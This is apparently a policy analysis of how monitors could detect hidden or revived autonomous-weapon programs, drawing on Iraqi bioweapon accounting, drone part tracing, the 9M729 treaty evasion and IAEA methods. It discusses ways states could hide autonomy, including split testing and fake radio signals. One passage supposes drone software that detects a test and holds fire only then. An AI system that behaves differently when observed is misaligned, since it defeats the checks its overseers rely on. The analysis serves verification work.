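Iraq claimed that the 17 tons had gone to hospitals, where rioters destroyed them after the war along with the paperwork. But Iraq also said that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had resupplied the looted hospitals from the remaining stock. The shipment had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally get packs of a kilogram or less because medium spoils soon after opening. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

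A material balance shows only that something is missing, but the inspectors had other evidence of what it was for. Iraq had falsified an end-user certificate, in which a buyer states where goods will go, for a fermenter at the Al Hakam factory. According to a later UN account (2003), former suppliers provided information about both the equipment and the growth medium. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, the inspectors attempted a material balance in autumn 1994, interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, and confronted the government in February 1995.

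Trade data helped to obtain Iraq's admission on 1 July 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons. Iraq still denied having filled any weapons with them, and changed this story only in August, prompted by the defection of Hussein Kamel, a general who had run the weapons programs and fled to Jordan. Iraq also had a strong reason to answer questions, because it wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions. The UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) recounts that Iraq's deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological issue if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. A state under no such pressure could have left the 17 tons unexplained.

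The method was also slow, and easy to resist once Iraq understood it. Seven years passed between the shipment and the admission. The inspectors suspected that Iraq then adjusted its production figures to account for the missing medium. By 1999 they had given up on a biological balance because, according to a UN (1999) report, there was "no firm basis for either side". The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make growth medium itself, which import records would not have shown.

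### Looking for an equivalent in a drone

The closest recent parallel is carbon fibre. Udinmwen (2026), in *China says it didn't start the war*, reports that a Chinese state-owned company shipped 46 tons of it to Russia, allegedly enough for about 1,300 attack drones, or about 35 kilograms per drone. The conversion assumes that all the fibre went into drones, and it doesn't show how those drones would choose their targets.

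Comparing imports with known uses works badly for parts with many civilian buyers. If a country imports 200,000 small AI computers a year for robots, cameras and delivery drones, and can account for 95% of them, the other 10,000 might be in warehouses, on scrap heaps or in as many as 10,000 weapons. In Iraq, by contrast, the unexplained growth medium was about 80 times a year's civilian use, so ordinary bookkeeping errors could not have hidden it.

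Customs services mostly share one list of codes, the Harmonized System, and the main parts of an attack drone appear in it as follows.

| Part | Where it appears | Civilian demand | Does it indicate autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes and engines | Complete drones under 8806, piston engines under 8407 | Large for small drones, modest for the engines of long-range ones | No |
| Cameras and seekers | Cameras under 8525; military seekers usually need an export licence | Huge for cameras, almost none for military seekers | Weakly, since a seeker may follow a target that a person chose |
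| AI processors | Chips under 8542, finished modules usually as computers under 8471 | Huge | Only that such software could run on board |
| Radio links | 8517, together with phones and routers | Huge, but much smaller for long-range drone modems | A missing link suggests that nobody controls the drone in flight |
| Warheads | 9306, together with bombs and missiles; arms export licence | None | No |

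The heading for complete drones, which dates from 2022, has separate codes for those "for remote-controlled flight only". These codes depend on how a drone is flown, so they don't show whether it can select targets itself. A crop-spraying drone that follows a programmed route falls outside them, while a drone that a person steers by hand could fall within them and still have software that picks its targets.

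Engines are the best part to count, because each long-range attack drone needs one and few consumers buy them. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* cites a Ukrainian officer's 2023 report that Russia had begun putting a Chinese engine, the MD550, into the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136. An analyst with complete records of engine imports could estimate how many drones Russia was able to build. But exporters can lie about what they are shipping. Reuters reported in 2025 that engines for another Russian attack drone had left China described as "cooling units".

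A camera on a drone does not show that the drone is autonomous. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* explains that cameras and modems let Russian operators adjust a drone's course in real time, which is human control rather than autonomy. A newer model, the Geran-4, also navigates by camera. InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026) summarizes a study of one such drone's computer, in which a Ukrainian specialist identified 105 electronic parts, at least 80 of them from American companies. Someone had scraped the markings off many of the processors. Even a full list of parts would not identify the software, as is also true of the Jetson Orin modules in other Russian drones.

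An analyst can get closer to a balance for autonomy by comparing the number of radio modems with the number of engines. Suppose a factory imported 3,000 engines and only 1,000 long-range modems, and had no other source of either. About 2,000 of its drones would fly without an operator. But those drones might be flying to coordinates entered before launch, as the early Gerans did, according to DroneXL (2026). An autonomous swarm might also need many modems, because its drones have to exchange data with one another.

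### Tracing parts from the wreckage back to the seller

Most recent investigations start with a downed drone. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) describes the work in Ukraine of Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organization that documents weapons in war zones. CAR's investigators photograph each part, record its markings and ask the manufacturer who bought it, then follow the part through distributors. They sent manufacturers more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

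CAR examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 were foreign. CAR found no evidence that any manufacturer had exported drone or missile parts directly to Russia since the 2022 invasion. Most of the diversion happened later in the supply chain, and hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors. A monitor could watch a few distributors much more easily than hundreds of manufacturers. The sample is not random, though, because CAR examines only the wreckage it can reach.

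Journalists have also used leaked customs records. Kyiv Independent's *Investigation*, the work of eight newsrooms, traced an Austrian motion sensor that Ukrainian military intelligence found in a Geran-2 in 2025. The manufacturer said it had delivered the sensor to a Hong Kong company in July 2024, for a Chinese customer whose contract ruled out military use. Russian customs records showed no deliveries of the manufacturer's products after early 2024. The reporters concluded that the sensor had probably entered Russia inside a Chinese servo drive, a motor unit. The customs form would then have listed only the servo drive, so a search for the sensor would have found nothing.

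The records were more useful for identifying traders. Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions* reports that 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, sent Russia 672 shipments of sanctioned European-made components between January 2024 and March 2025. Ukrainian intelligence, however, told DW that Russia mostly orders the German transistors directly from Germany through dummy companies. Both accounts may be right, since smuggled parts do not appear in Russian import records.

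Reporters can also approach a seller directly. After a radio modem was found in a Geran-5, journalists posed as a Russian military supplier and contacted the modem's Chinese maker. *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the company sent them a $2.87 million invoice for 500 modems and did not object to military use. This is good evidence that the maker was willing to sell, but it does not show how many modems Russia had bought.

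### How long the tracing takes

Parts reach the battlefield much faster than investigators can trace how they got there. CAR found a Chinese voltage converter made in January 2023 in a drone that came down that April. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* reports that American parts made in late 2025 were found in drones in late March 2026. In November 2026, YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* described a downed Geran-4 containing chips dated March 2026.

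These intervals depend only on when the part was made, which anyone can read from a marking. Finding out who sold it takes longer. The Austrian sensor's route became public in February 2026, about 19 months after the delivery to Hong Kong. Two European components that CAR traced had left for Hong Kong in December 2017 and April 2021, but CAR did not find them in North Korean missiles until 2024.

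A state could build and use a first batch of drones in that time. Tracing is more valuable for the second batch, because analysts who know a trader's name can look up its later shipments. CAR ran a similar search on KB Navis, a Russian maker of satellite-navigation units for missiles. Commercial trade records showed that its European purchases stopped right after the 2022 invasion, while its trade with a company in China rose sharply. If a drone maker linked to a cancelled program began buying engines again, this kind of search might reveal the purchases before any attack.

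### The UN Register and export control lists

Complete weapons are easier to track than parts, at least in principle. The UN Register of Conventional Arms asks every member state to report its arms imports and exports from the previous year. According to *Armed uncrewed systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Register groups armed fixed-wing drones with combat aircraft in category IV and armed drones with rotors with attack helicopters in category V.

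Both definitions describe an aircraft that uses weapons such as missiles or bombs. A loitering munition is itself the weapon, so governments may disagree about which category it belongs in. Loitering munitions that can fly at least 25 kilometres arguably fit the Register's missile category, where a reader could mistake them for ordinary missiles. None of the categories depends on how a weapon selects its target.

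States report to the Register voluntarily. More than 120 did so in the best years, around 2000, but in recent years well under half of UN members have. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its more than 110 parties to report arms transfers, but compliance is falling there too. Its own figures show about 80 annual reports for 2021 and 70 for 2025, of which the UN received 41. Adding a question about autonomy to the Register would meet resistance, since at least one government has told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it is sceptical of widening its scope, according to a UN transcript.

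Sales of items on export control lists need a government licence, and the licence applications are a second source of data, though governments publish little of it. The main list for drones comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states that includes Russia but not China. Its members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports in Category I, which covers drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They have more freedom to approve exports in Category II, which includes drones that have the same range but carry less. A Geran-2 can fly about 2,000 kilometres but carries at most 90 kilograms of explosives, so it belongs in Category II. Hardly any of the parts CAR found inside such drones were on the regime's list.

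The United States has loosened its reading of these rules. In 2020 it decided to treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, and in September 2025 it began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Hayes sees such unilateral changes as a sign that technology was moving faster than members could agree. The changes will probably put more armed drones into circulation. They do not necessarily reduce what a monitor can learn, because the exporter still has to apply for a licence, but a drone's range, payload and speed do not show how its targets are selected.

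A newer list, which the G7 and the European Union updated in 2024, contains 50 customs codes for goods that Russia needs for its weapons, from microchips to machine tools. It matches the wreckage much more closely, covering more than 90% of the components in CAR's sample. However, the list is only guidance on where companies should be careful, and it does not by itself require a licence. Many of the goods also come from countries that do not apply it.

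### Where the method fails, and what licensing could add

Trade data would be most useful for monitoring a state that cannot make its own engines or seekers. If such a state had cancelled a drone program and stopped importing these parts, new orders would be worth investigating. A state that buys complete weapons is even easier to monitor, because the weapons need spare parts and maintenance. Israel sold Harpy drones to China in the 1990s, and about ten years later the United States objected when China sent some of them back to Israel for work.

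A state with its own industry can stop importing the components that would reveal a revived program. In one Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found that 29% of the parts dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 94% of those dated 2024. The only evidence left in trade data may then be earlier purchases of factory equipment. Correctiv, a German investigative newsroom, searched more than 860,000 Russian import records for machine tools and similar goods, and found that many had arrived before the invasion of Ukraine. A machine tool can make parts for years without appearing in customs records again.

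Small purchases of ordinary electronics are nearly as hard to follow. DroneXL reports that the component maker TDK admits small orders from distributors "cannot be fully traced in terms of their final use". CAR found no direct evidence for the popular claim that Russia strips refrigerators for missile chips, and Russia hardly needs to when traders will sell it the chips.

Trade data is least useful for tracking software, because a target-recognition program can be downloaded across a border without passing through customs. Some countries require a licence to send controlled software abroad, but this creates a record only if the sender applies for one. A government that writes its own code imports nothing, so there is no transfer to record.

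Licensing could help with the hardware. Hayes proposes requiring exporters to get a licence, even for unlisted goods, if they know or have reason to suspect that a buyer will use them for a prohibited purpose. The rule would start with drone parts. It would give distributors a reason to ask who their customers are, but it would not reach sellers in countries that don't take part, and a buyer can lie, as Iraq did about its fermenter.

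Under a system that the Security Council approved in 1996, Iraq and the governments exporting to it would each notify the UN of sales of listed dual-use goods, so that a shipment only one side reported would stand out. Inspectors could then look for the goods at the declared site or anywhere else in Iraq. States could copy the double notification, though probably not the inspections, for engines, military seekers and long-range drone modems. If the list included AI processors, the useful reports would be hard to find among millions of civilian sales.

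Exporters of finished weapons could also report whether each one has an autonomous mode, as governments could in a yearly table of their own programs. Sellers know this because they have to train the buyers' crews, and some manufacturers already advertise it. The reports would show which states had the capability from the day they bought the weapon.

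## What observers of weapons tests can see

A state that builds drones from its own parts may leave no trace in trade records, but it still has to test the drones. Governments have watched one another's weapons tests for decades, mostly to learn how far missiles can fly. The closest precedent for a hidden autonomous weapon is the 9M729, a cruise missile that Russia tested in a way that made each flight look legal.

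### Two permitted tests and a banned missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It allowed missiles of any range for ships and aircraft, and a state could test these from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base them on land.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes how Russia tested its 9M729 missile in two stages. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty allowed for short-range missiles. Together, the tests gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from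 a vehicle. Coats thought Russia had expected the legal cruise missiles it was developing at the same time to provide cover.

An observer who measured only the distances would have found no violation. To find it, analysts had to work out that the missile on the mobile launcher was the same one that had flown so far from the fixed launcher. *Missile Misdemeanours*, a 2019 report by the British parliament's Defence Committee, explains that the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. Short flights therefore did not make the missile legal. The CCW experts' definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on capability, so observers face much the same problem.

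The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces the first American concerns to 2008. American officials began mentioning them to members of Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested at the time that the accusation took years because intelligence agencies had disagreed about the missile, or because its early flights had been too short to break the treaty. Coats's account makes short early flights a less likely explanation, because the long flights came first. Analysts may also have needed time to connect the two kinds of test.

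Russia denied having any such missile until late 2017, when the United States published its Russian name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile, which it had apparently been deploying for about a year, but said that a launch to maximum range had covered less than 480 kilometres. The United States had privately given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but it published little of its evidence. Coats believed that Russia kept asking for more to find out how the Americans had detected the violation.

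In January 2019 Russia showed the canister of its 9M729 missile to reporters and foreign military attachés. NATO officials stayed away, and American officials pointed out that a canister does not show how far a missile can fly. Russia had reportedly offered to demonstrate that the missile could not reach the range banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. A demonstration would have proved little, because Russia could have used a missile with a half-empty fuel tank. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and gave notice of withdrawal in February. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

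### What the allies could check for themselves

NATO's statements became firmer during 2018. In July the allies called a violation "the most plausible assessment", and by December they had "concluded" that the missile broke the treaty, according to the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*. President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, which gave the allies a political reason to present a united position, so the firmer wording does not show that they had all examined the evidence.

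At least one ally, the Netherlands, said it could independently confirm the violation of the INF treaty. Its foreign and defence ministers made this claim in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), a letter to parliament, but did not explain how they could confirm it. The Dutch Socialist Party complained in *Termination of the INF treaty must be prevented at all costs* (2019) that not even members of parliament had seen proof. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis also found in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* that the accusations were hard to evaluate, partly because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

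Physical evidence became public six years after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes photographs of debris marked 9M729 from a 5 October attack on a Ukrainian village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. A military source said a 9M729 fired that day had flown over 1,200 kilometres. This strongly suggests the Americans had been right, although Russia had been free to extend the missile's range since 2019.

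Two countries with good sensors can each measure the length of a flight independently. They would find it much harder to tell from a distance whether a drone had picked its own target, and a small state without satellites would probably have to rely on an ally's account.

### Cooperative tools, and which still operate

During a test, a missile usually radios data about its performance to the ground. A rival who can record and decode this data, called telemetry, learns a good deal about the missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the SALT II treaty of 1979 banned states from withholding telemetry when this would impede verification, but let the testing state decide when it would. The stricter 1991 START treaty required the United States and Russia, with limited exceptions, to leave telemetry from their long-range ballistic missiles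 unencrypted and hand over recordings. According to the treaty's telemetry protocol on the Federation of American Scientists website, they also had to explain the data format within 65 days, including the number of bits in a word.

New START, which took effect in 2011, required the United States and Russia to exchange recordings from no more than five missile tests a year. They settled on one launch each for 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, objected that Russia could choose an ageing missile and encrypt the data from its new ones. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that the treaty had less need of the data because it did not limit new types of ballistic missile. In a system for detecting new weapons, the same gap would be a serious flaw.

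Telemetry from a drone could reveal a lot if it included the objects the drone had detected and the commands it had received. But a drone that lands after a test can store this data on board and transmit nothing.

Inspectors could also examine weapons as they left the factory. Under the INF Treaty, Americans watched the gate of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Besides the neutron measurements that distinguished the two missiles' warheads, they had an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside its railcar, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts that a missile left the plant in March 1990 while the two sides disagreed about whether the machine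 was ready.

The British committee regarded the end of inspections in 2001 as a flaw that gave Russia a chance to cheat. That view is reasonable, but inspectors at Votkinsk might well have missed the 9M729, because a different organization, the Novator design bureau, developed it. For drones, a factory X-ray would show the parts but not whether the software waits for human approval.

SALT II, which never formally entered into force, required bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles to look different from those that could not. On new types, the difference had to be related to carrying the missiles. A stripe painted on every drone that needs an operator's approval to attack would not meet that standard, because it has nothing to do with how the drone attacks. A separate firing circuit that only an operator's signal can close would come closer, but inspectors would have to open the drone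 to see it.

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It grew out of a 1986 agreement under which the two Cold War alliances invited observers to some of each other's exercises. The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area the document covers must demonstrate the weapon to the others within a year. By then the tests are over, and a software update to an old drone would hardly count as a new type. States must also invite observers to large exercises, generally those with at least 13,000 troops, but a few dozen people might be able to run an exercise with a thousand drones.

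The Vienna Document seems to be the only one of these arrangements still in force in December 2026, and Russia largely stopped taking part after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No talks on a replacement were under way that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The United States and Russia still have their satellites and listening stations, which they would operate with or without a treaty. But they are no longer bound by New START's ban on concealing missiles at test ranges from those satellites.

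### Two flights of LOCAAS

None of these arrangements covered the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small American missile that could search for its own targets but never entered service. Two of its test flights show what observers could have learned about its autonomy.

In one test, in about 1998, a Cessna released an unpowered version of the missile 1.8 kilometres from a group of targets. Warwick reports that the missile picked out a Scud launcher, a truck that carries a ballistic missile, from among tanks. It had no warhead, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit.

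AeroSpace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005) gives the company's account of the other flight, in Florida on 21 October 2005. A powered version flew more than 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) in about 15 minutes, searching for targets with its laser radar and reporting what it found. An Air Force operator with a laptop used a commercial satellite link to redirect it towards a moving vehicle, and could also have told it to break off or abort.

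Satellite photographs would have shown little of either flight. The first probably lasted less than a minute, so a satellite would have had to be overhead at that moment to photograph it. A photograph taken before the flight might have shown a Scud launcher parked among tanks. An analyst could have guessed that the Air Force was testing whether a weapon could tell the launcher from the tanks, but the same arrangement would suit a test in which a pilot picked the target. A photograph of the second flight would have shown at most a small aircraft, a smaller missile and a vehicle.

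Someone with a radio receiver near the range might have noticed a difference between the two flights. Warwick mentions no link to an operator in the first, so there may have been no commands to intercept, while the missile in the second exchanged signals with a satellite. This difference would not have shown which missile was autonomous, though a listener could easily have concluded that only the first was. A missile flying to stored coordinates also needs no commands, and the satellite link did not make the second missile any less able to find targets by itself.

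An invited observer would have learned the most. At the first flight, the observer could have watched the missile head for the launcher, but could not have ruled out that someone had entered the launcher's position beforehand. Moving the vehicles just before the release would have shown whether anyone had. At the second flight, the observer could have watched the operator send the new target and the missile change course. To learn what the missile would have done without the operator, the observer would have had to persuade the Air Force to repeat the flight without sending the missile any instructions.

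A state could split its testing of an autonomous weapon into two such tests, much as Russia did with the 9M729. It could fly an unarmed drone that finds and ranks vehicles by itself, calling this a surveillance test, and then fly an armed drone that attacks only when an operator approves. Each test would look legal under a rule requiring human approval, and engineers could later load the first drone's software into the second. Analysts would again have to connect the two tests, but they could not do so by recognizing the same missile on another launcher.

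### Outward signs of an autonomous attack

An observer can look for behaviour that would be hard to explain if a person were approving each attack. But every such sign has innocent explanations, and a state can avoid showing it.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks after losing its radio link | A person had already chosen the target, or the drone is flying to stored coordinates | Keep a radio transmitting meaningless signals |
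| A drone reacts faster than a person could | An operator approved the target in advance | Program a delay of several seconds |
| There are too few operators for the number of drones | Most of the drones are only following routes, or other operators are working elsewhere | Seat extra people at consoles |

A drone that emits no radio signals may still be under human control. In Ukraine, both armies steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, whose signals a radio receiver can't detect.

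The signs are more useful in combination. Suppose an observer counts 20 attacks on different vehicles within 30 seconds and sees two operators. If an operator needs 10 seconds to examine a target and approve an attack, the two of them could have approved at most

2 × 30 / 10 = 6

attacks in that time. The state would have to explain the other 14. It might reply that the operators had approved all 20 targets before the count began. That explanation would fail if some of the vehicles had driven onto the range only a few seconds before the drones hit them. It might instead say that more operators were working in another city, which the observer could not check from the range.

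An army would lose little by using the countermeasures during a test. A programmed delay, for example, would slow the drones, but the army could remove it before a war.

### Simulations and closed ranges

Engineers can do much of their testing without flying a weapon. They can run target-recognition software on recorded video thousands of times, or carry a sensor over a range on an ordinary aircraft. In the October 2005 test, a real LOCAAS missile searched and coordinated attacks with three others that were simulated on a computer, so an observer on the ground would have seen only one missile.

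In December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, said his forces were using both simulations and live exercises for the renamed Replicator program. He said the live exercises took place "in secure spaces" outside the Western Pacific, which Breaking Defense took to mean a safe distance from foreign observers. The remark partly supports Gubrud and Altmann's argument that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing. It also shows that a government can hold tests where its rivals will struggle to observe them, even when no treaty forbids the tests.

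Small drones are easier to test in secret than missiles. A missile like the 9M729, with an estimated range of 2,500 kilometres, needs a long flight path that radars can follow, whereas a state can test a small drone's ability to find dummy vehicles inside a hangar. Large swarms and long-range drones need more space, and a state may have to warn civilian pilots to keep away, often in public notices. An analyst could learn from such a notice when and where to look, but not which of the drones' decisions were automated.

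### A demonstration in which observers cut the link

Observers could learn more if they controlled part of the test. Suppose a state says its armed drone never attacks without an operator's approval, and agrees to demonstrate this. Foreign observers pick a drone at random from the state's stock, so the state cannot prepare a special one, as Russia could have done with the 9M729. They arrange target vehicles on a range, and the drone flies with a dummy warhead. They also hold a switch that can cut its radio link at any time.

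The best moment to cut the link between the drone and its operator is after the drone has marked a vehicle on the operator's screen but before the operator has approved an attack. If the drone attacks anyway, it has failed the test. If the observers cut the link after the approval, a drone that carries on is only finishing an attack that a person ordered, so the rules would have to allow it. The observers should also try leaving the link on while the operator does nothing, because the software may treat a lost link and a silent operator differently.

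Such a demonstration would not require the state to reveal any code, but it would reveal some of the vehicles the drone recognizes and what the drone does when it loses contact, which an enemy with jammers would like to know. The state might therefore accept a demonstration for a drone it sells abroad but refuse one for its newest drone.

A failure would be strong evidence that the drone can select and attack a target by itself. A pass would show only that one drone held its fire that day. The drone might have another mode, and the army could change the software afterwards, as it could after a code inspection.

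The software might also detect that it was being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. A drone could similarly hold its fire whenever it was at a known test range, so repeating the demonstration there would not expose it. Observers could make this harder by choosing the place at short notice. They could also record a hash of the software and compare it with hashes of the software on drones they inspected later. Even then, a pass would be better evidence of compliance with a promise that operators approve every attack than with a promise not to have the capability to attack without them.

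## Whether combined signals give enough warning, and what happens after detection

A drone that passes a demonstration may still have a hidden autonomous mode, and a new budget line or a large order for engines can have an innocent explanation. Analysts therefore compare several kinds of evidence, hoping that a state cannot hide all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has assessed nuclear programs this way since the 1990s.

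### Assessing a state as a whole

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states declared to them. Then they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting. According to the IAEA (2013), its governing board asked the agency between 1991 and 1993 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. At the end of 1993 the agency began developing ways to consider "a State as a whole". Its analysts now compare inspection results with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and news reports. They also work out how a particular state could acquire bomb material and which routes are most plausible, so that inspectors know where to look first.

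When the evidence is good enough, the agency draws what it calls the broader conclusion. A paper from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, defines this as a finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. Only states that have accepted the agency's wider inspection rights are eligible. According to the EU (2026), the agency has drawn the conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. Establishing that a state is hiding nothing takes years, even with inspectors on the ground and material they can weigh.

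Monitors could use the same method for autonomous weapons by listing the ways a state could get one, such as developing a new drone, updating an old one or buying one abroad, and looking for evidence of each. They could not rely on the same kind of measurements because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, AI systems have no physical quantity that experts can check against an objective standard. Analysts who disagree about the purpose of a software contract may never settle the matter, because they have nothing to retest as they would with a uranium sample.

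### Which layers of AI verification carry over to weapons

Baker and colleagues propose a similar combination for verifying international agreements on the most powerful AI models. Three of their six layers use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and espionage. Each layer, if fully built, is supposed to be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

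The hardware layers mostly do not carry over to weapons, because monitors first have to know where the computers are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. Nobody has a comparable list of the offices where people write drone software. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced AI chips. Tracking chips is less helpful for drones, which can run on ordinary civilian computers.

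Data center monitoring could still catch one kind of work, training a very large model to command thousands of drones together, because this might need enough computing power for inspectors to notice. They would then have to work out that the model was for weapons, which its power consumption would not show.

The layers that rely on people carry over much better, since a programmer can reveal a secret targeting mode as easily as a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be useful for many kinds of promise. Inspectors could interview the engineers on a drone project separately, ask each what happens when the operator does nothing, and follow up on conflicting answers. These methods also need little new technology, whereas Scher and Thiergart expect most of the other mechanisms to need years of research.

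Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but the three that remain for weapons could all fail for the same reason. A team of twenty loyal people in a country that punishes leaks severely could defeat the whistleblower program, the interviews and probably the spies. The three layers therefore give much less protection than three independent ones would.

### How much three weak signals add up to

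Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a state is reviving a cancelled program at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees three signals. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is if the state is reviving the program than if it is not. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

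| Signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A new budget line for target recognition | 3 |
| Renewed orders for drone engines | 2 |
| Test flights over groups of parked vehicles | 4 |

If the signals are independent, the analyst multiplies the starting odds by all three ratios:

(1/9) × 3 × 2 × 4 = 24/9

Odds of 24 to 9 are a probability of 24/33, or about 73%. Together, the three signals make a revival more likely than not, though each would have been easy to dismiss on its own.

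But the signals may have a common cause. An army that buys an ordinary remotely controlled drone also pays for cameras that recognize vehicles, orders engines and flies the drone over parked trucks. Once the analyst has seen one signal, the other two are less surprising and should count for less. If all three together have a ratio of only 6, the odds are 6 to 9 and the probability is 40%. The two calculations use the same evidence and differ only in how the analyst judges the signals to be related.

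Analysts should also count the signals they looked for and did not find. Suppose observers would see suspicious test flights 40% of the time if the state were reviving the program and 10% of the time if it were not, which gives the ratio of 4 above. Seeing none then has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. With the budget line and the engines but no test flights, the odds would be

(1/9) × 3 × 2 × 0.67 ≈ 4/9

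which is a probability of about 31%, even if the signals are independent. This adjustment is only fair if somebody was actually watching the test ranges.

The starting figure of 10% is the least well-supported number, because the American programs that returned openly are poor evidence of how often other states revive programs in secret. An analyst who started at 2% would reach about 33% after seeing the same three independent signals, and one who started at 30% would reach about 91%. Two governments could therefore share all their evidence and still disagree about whether to accuse a third.

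### The false-alarm problem

A monitoring system that watches many states will sometimes flag innocent ones. Suppose it watches 40 states, of which 4 are reviving programs, and that it catches half of the revivals and wrongly flags 5% of the other states:

- true alarms: 4 × 0.5 = 2
- false alarms: 36 × 0.05 = 1.8

Even with a 5% error rate, a flagged state is therefore only slightly more likely to be reviving a program than not. The system also misses two revivals. If just one of the 40 states were reviving a program, only about a fifth of the alarms would be true.

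False alarms also accumulate. If the system repeated its assessment every year and its errors were independent from year to year, it would wrongly flag about 8 of the 36 innocent states at least once in five years. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same few states, such as those with large drone industries and secretive ministries. Fewer states would then face false accusations, but those few might stop cooperating.

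A second, closer look at flagged states can make accusations much more reliable. Suppose monitors question each flagged state, ask for a visit and study its answers, and that this confirms 80% of the real revivals among them and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. That would leave 1.6 true alarms and 0.18 false ones, so about 90% of the remaining accusations would be correct. However, the second look takes time, and the system would catch only 40% of revivals instead of 50%.

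### Years for an airframe, weeks for software

Whether monitors have time for a second look depends on how long the restart takes. If the program needs a new airframe, they have years. The powered version of the LOCAAS missile took at least four years to go from contract to flight tests, and the X-47B first flew about five years after the Pentagon's budget had revealed the Navy's plans. Neither was ready for combat at that point. Secrecy shortens the warning but need not eliminate it. The United States publicly accused Russia over the hidden 9M729 missile about two years before Russia apparently began to deploy it.

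For a drone already in service, most of the same evidence would come too late.

| Evidence | Delay | For a new airframe | For a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget documents | Up to a year, because governments publish them annually | Probably in time | Too late, and the cost may not show |
| Tracing of parts | About 19 months for an Austrian sensor in a Russian drone | Probably in time to affect mass production | No new parts to trace |
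| Leaks from insiders | Almost two and a half years for the details of Total Information Awareness | Possibly in time | Probably too late |

The war in Ukraine has made the software case much more realistic, because both sides now add small computers to cheap drones. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, said it would deliver 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. The kit lets a drone follow a target that an operator has already picked, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in early 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army therefore has good reason to buy tens of thousands of these kits even if it doesn't want drones that choose their own targets.

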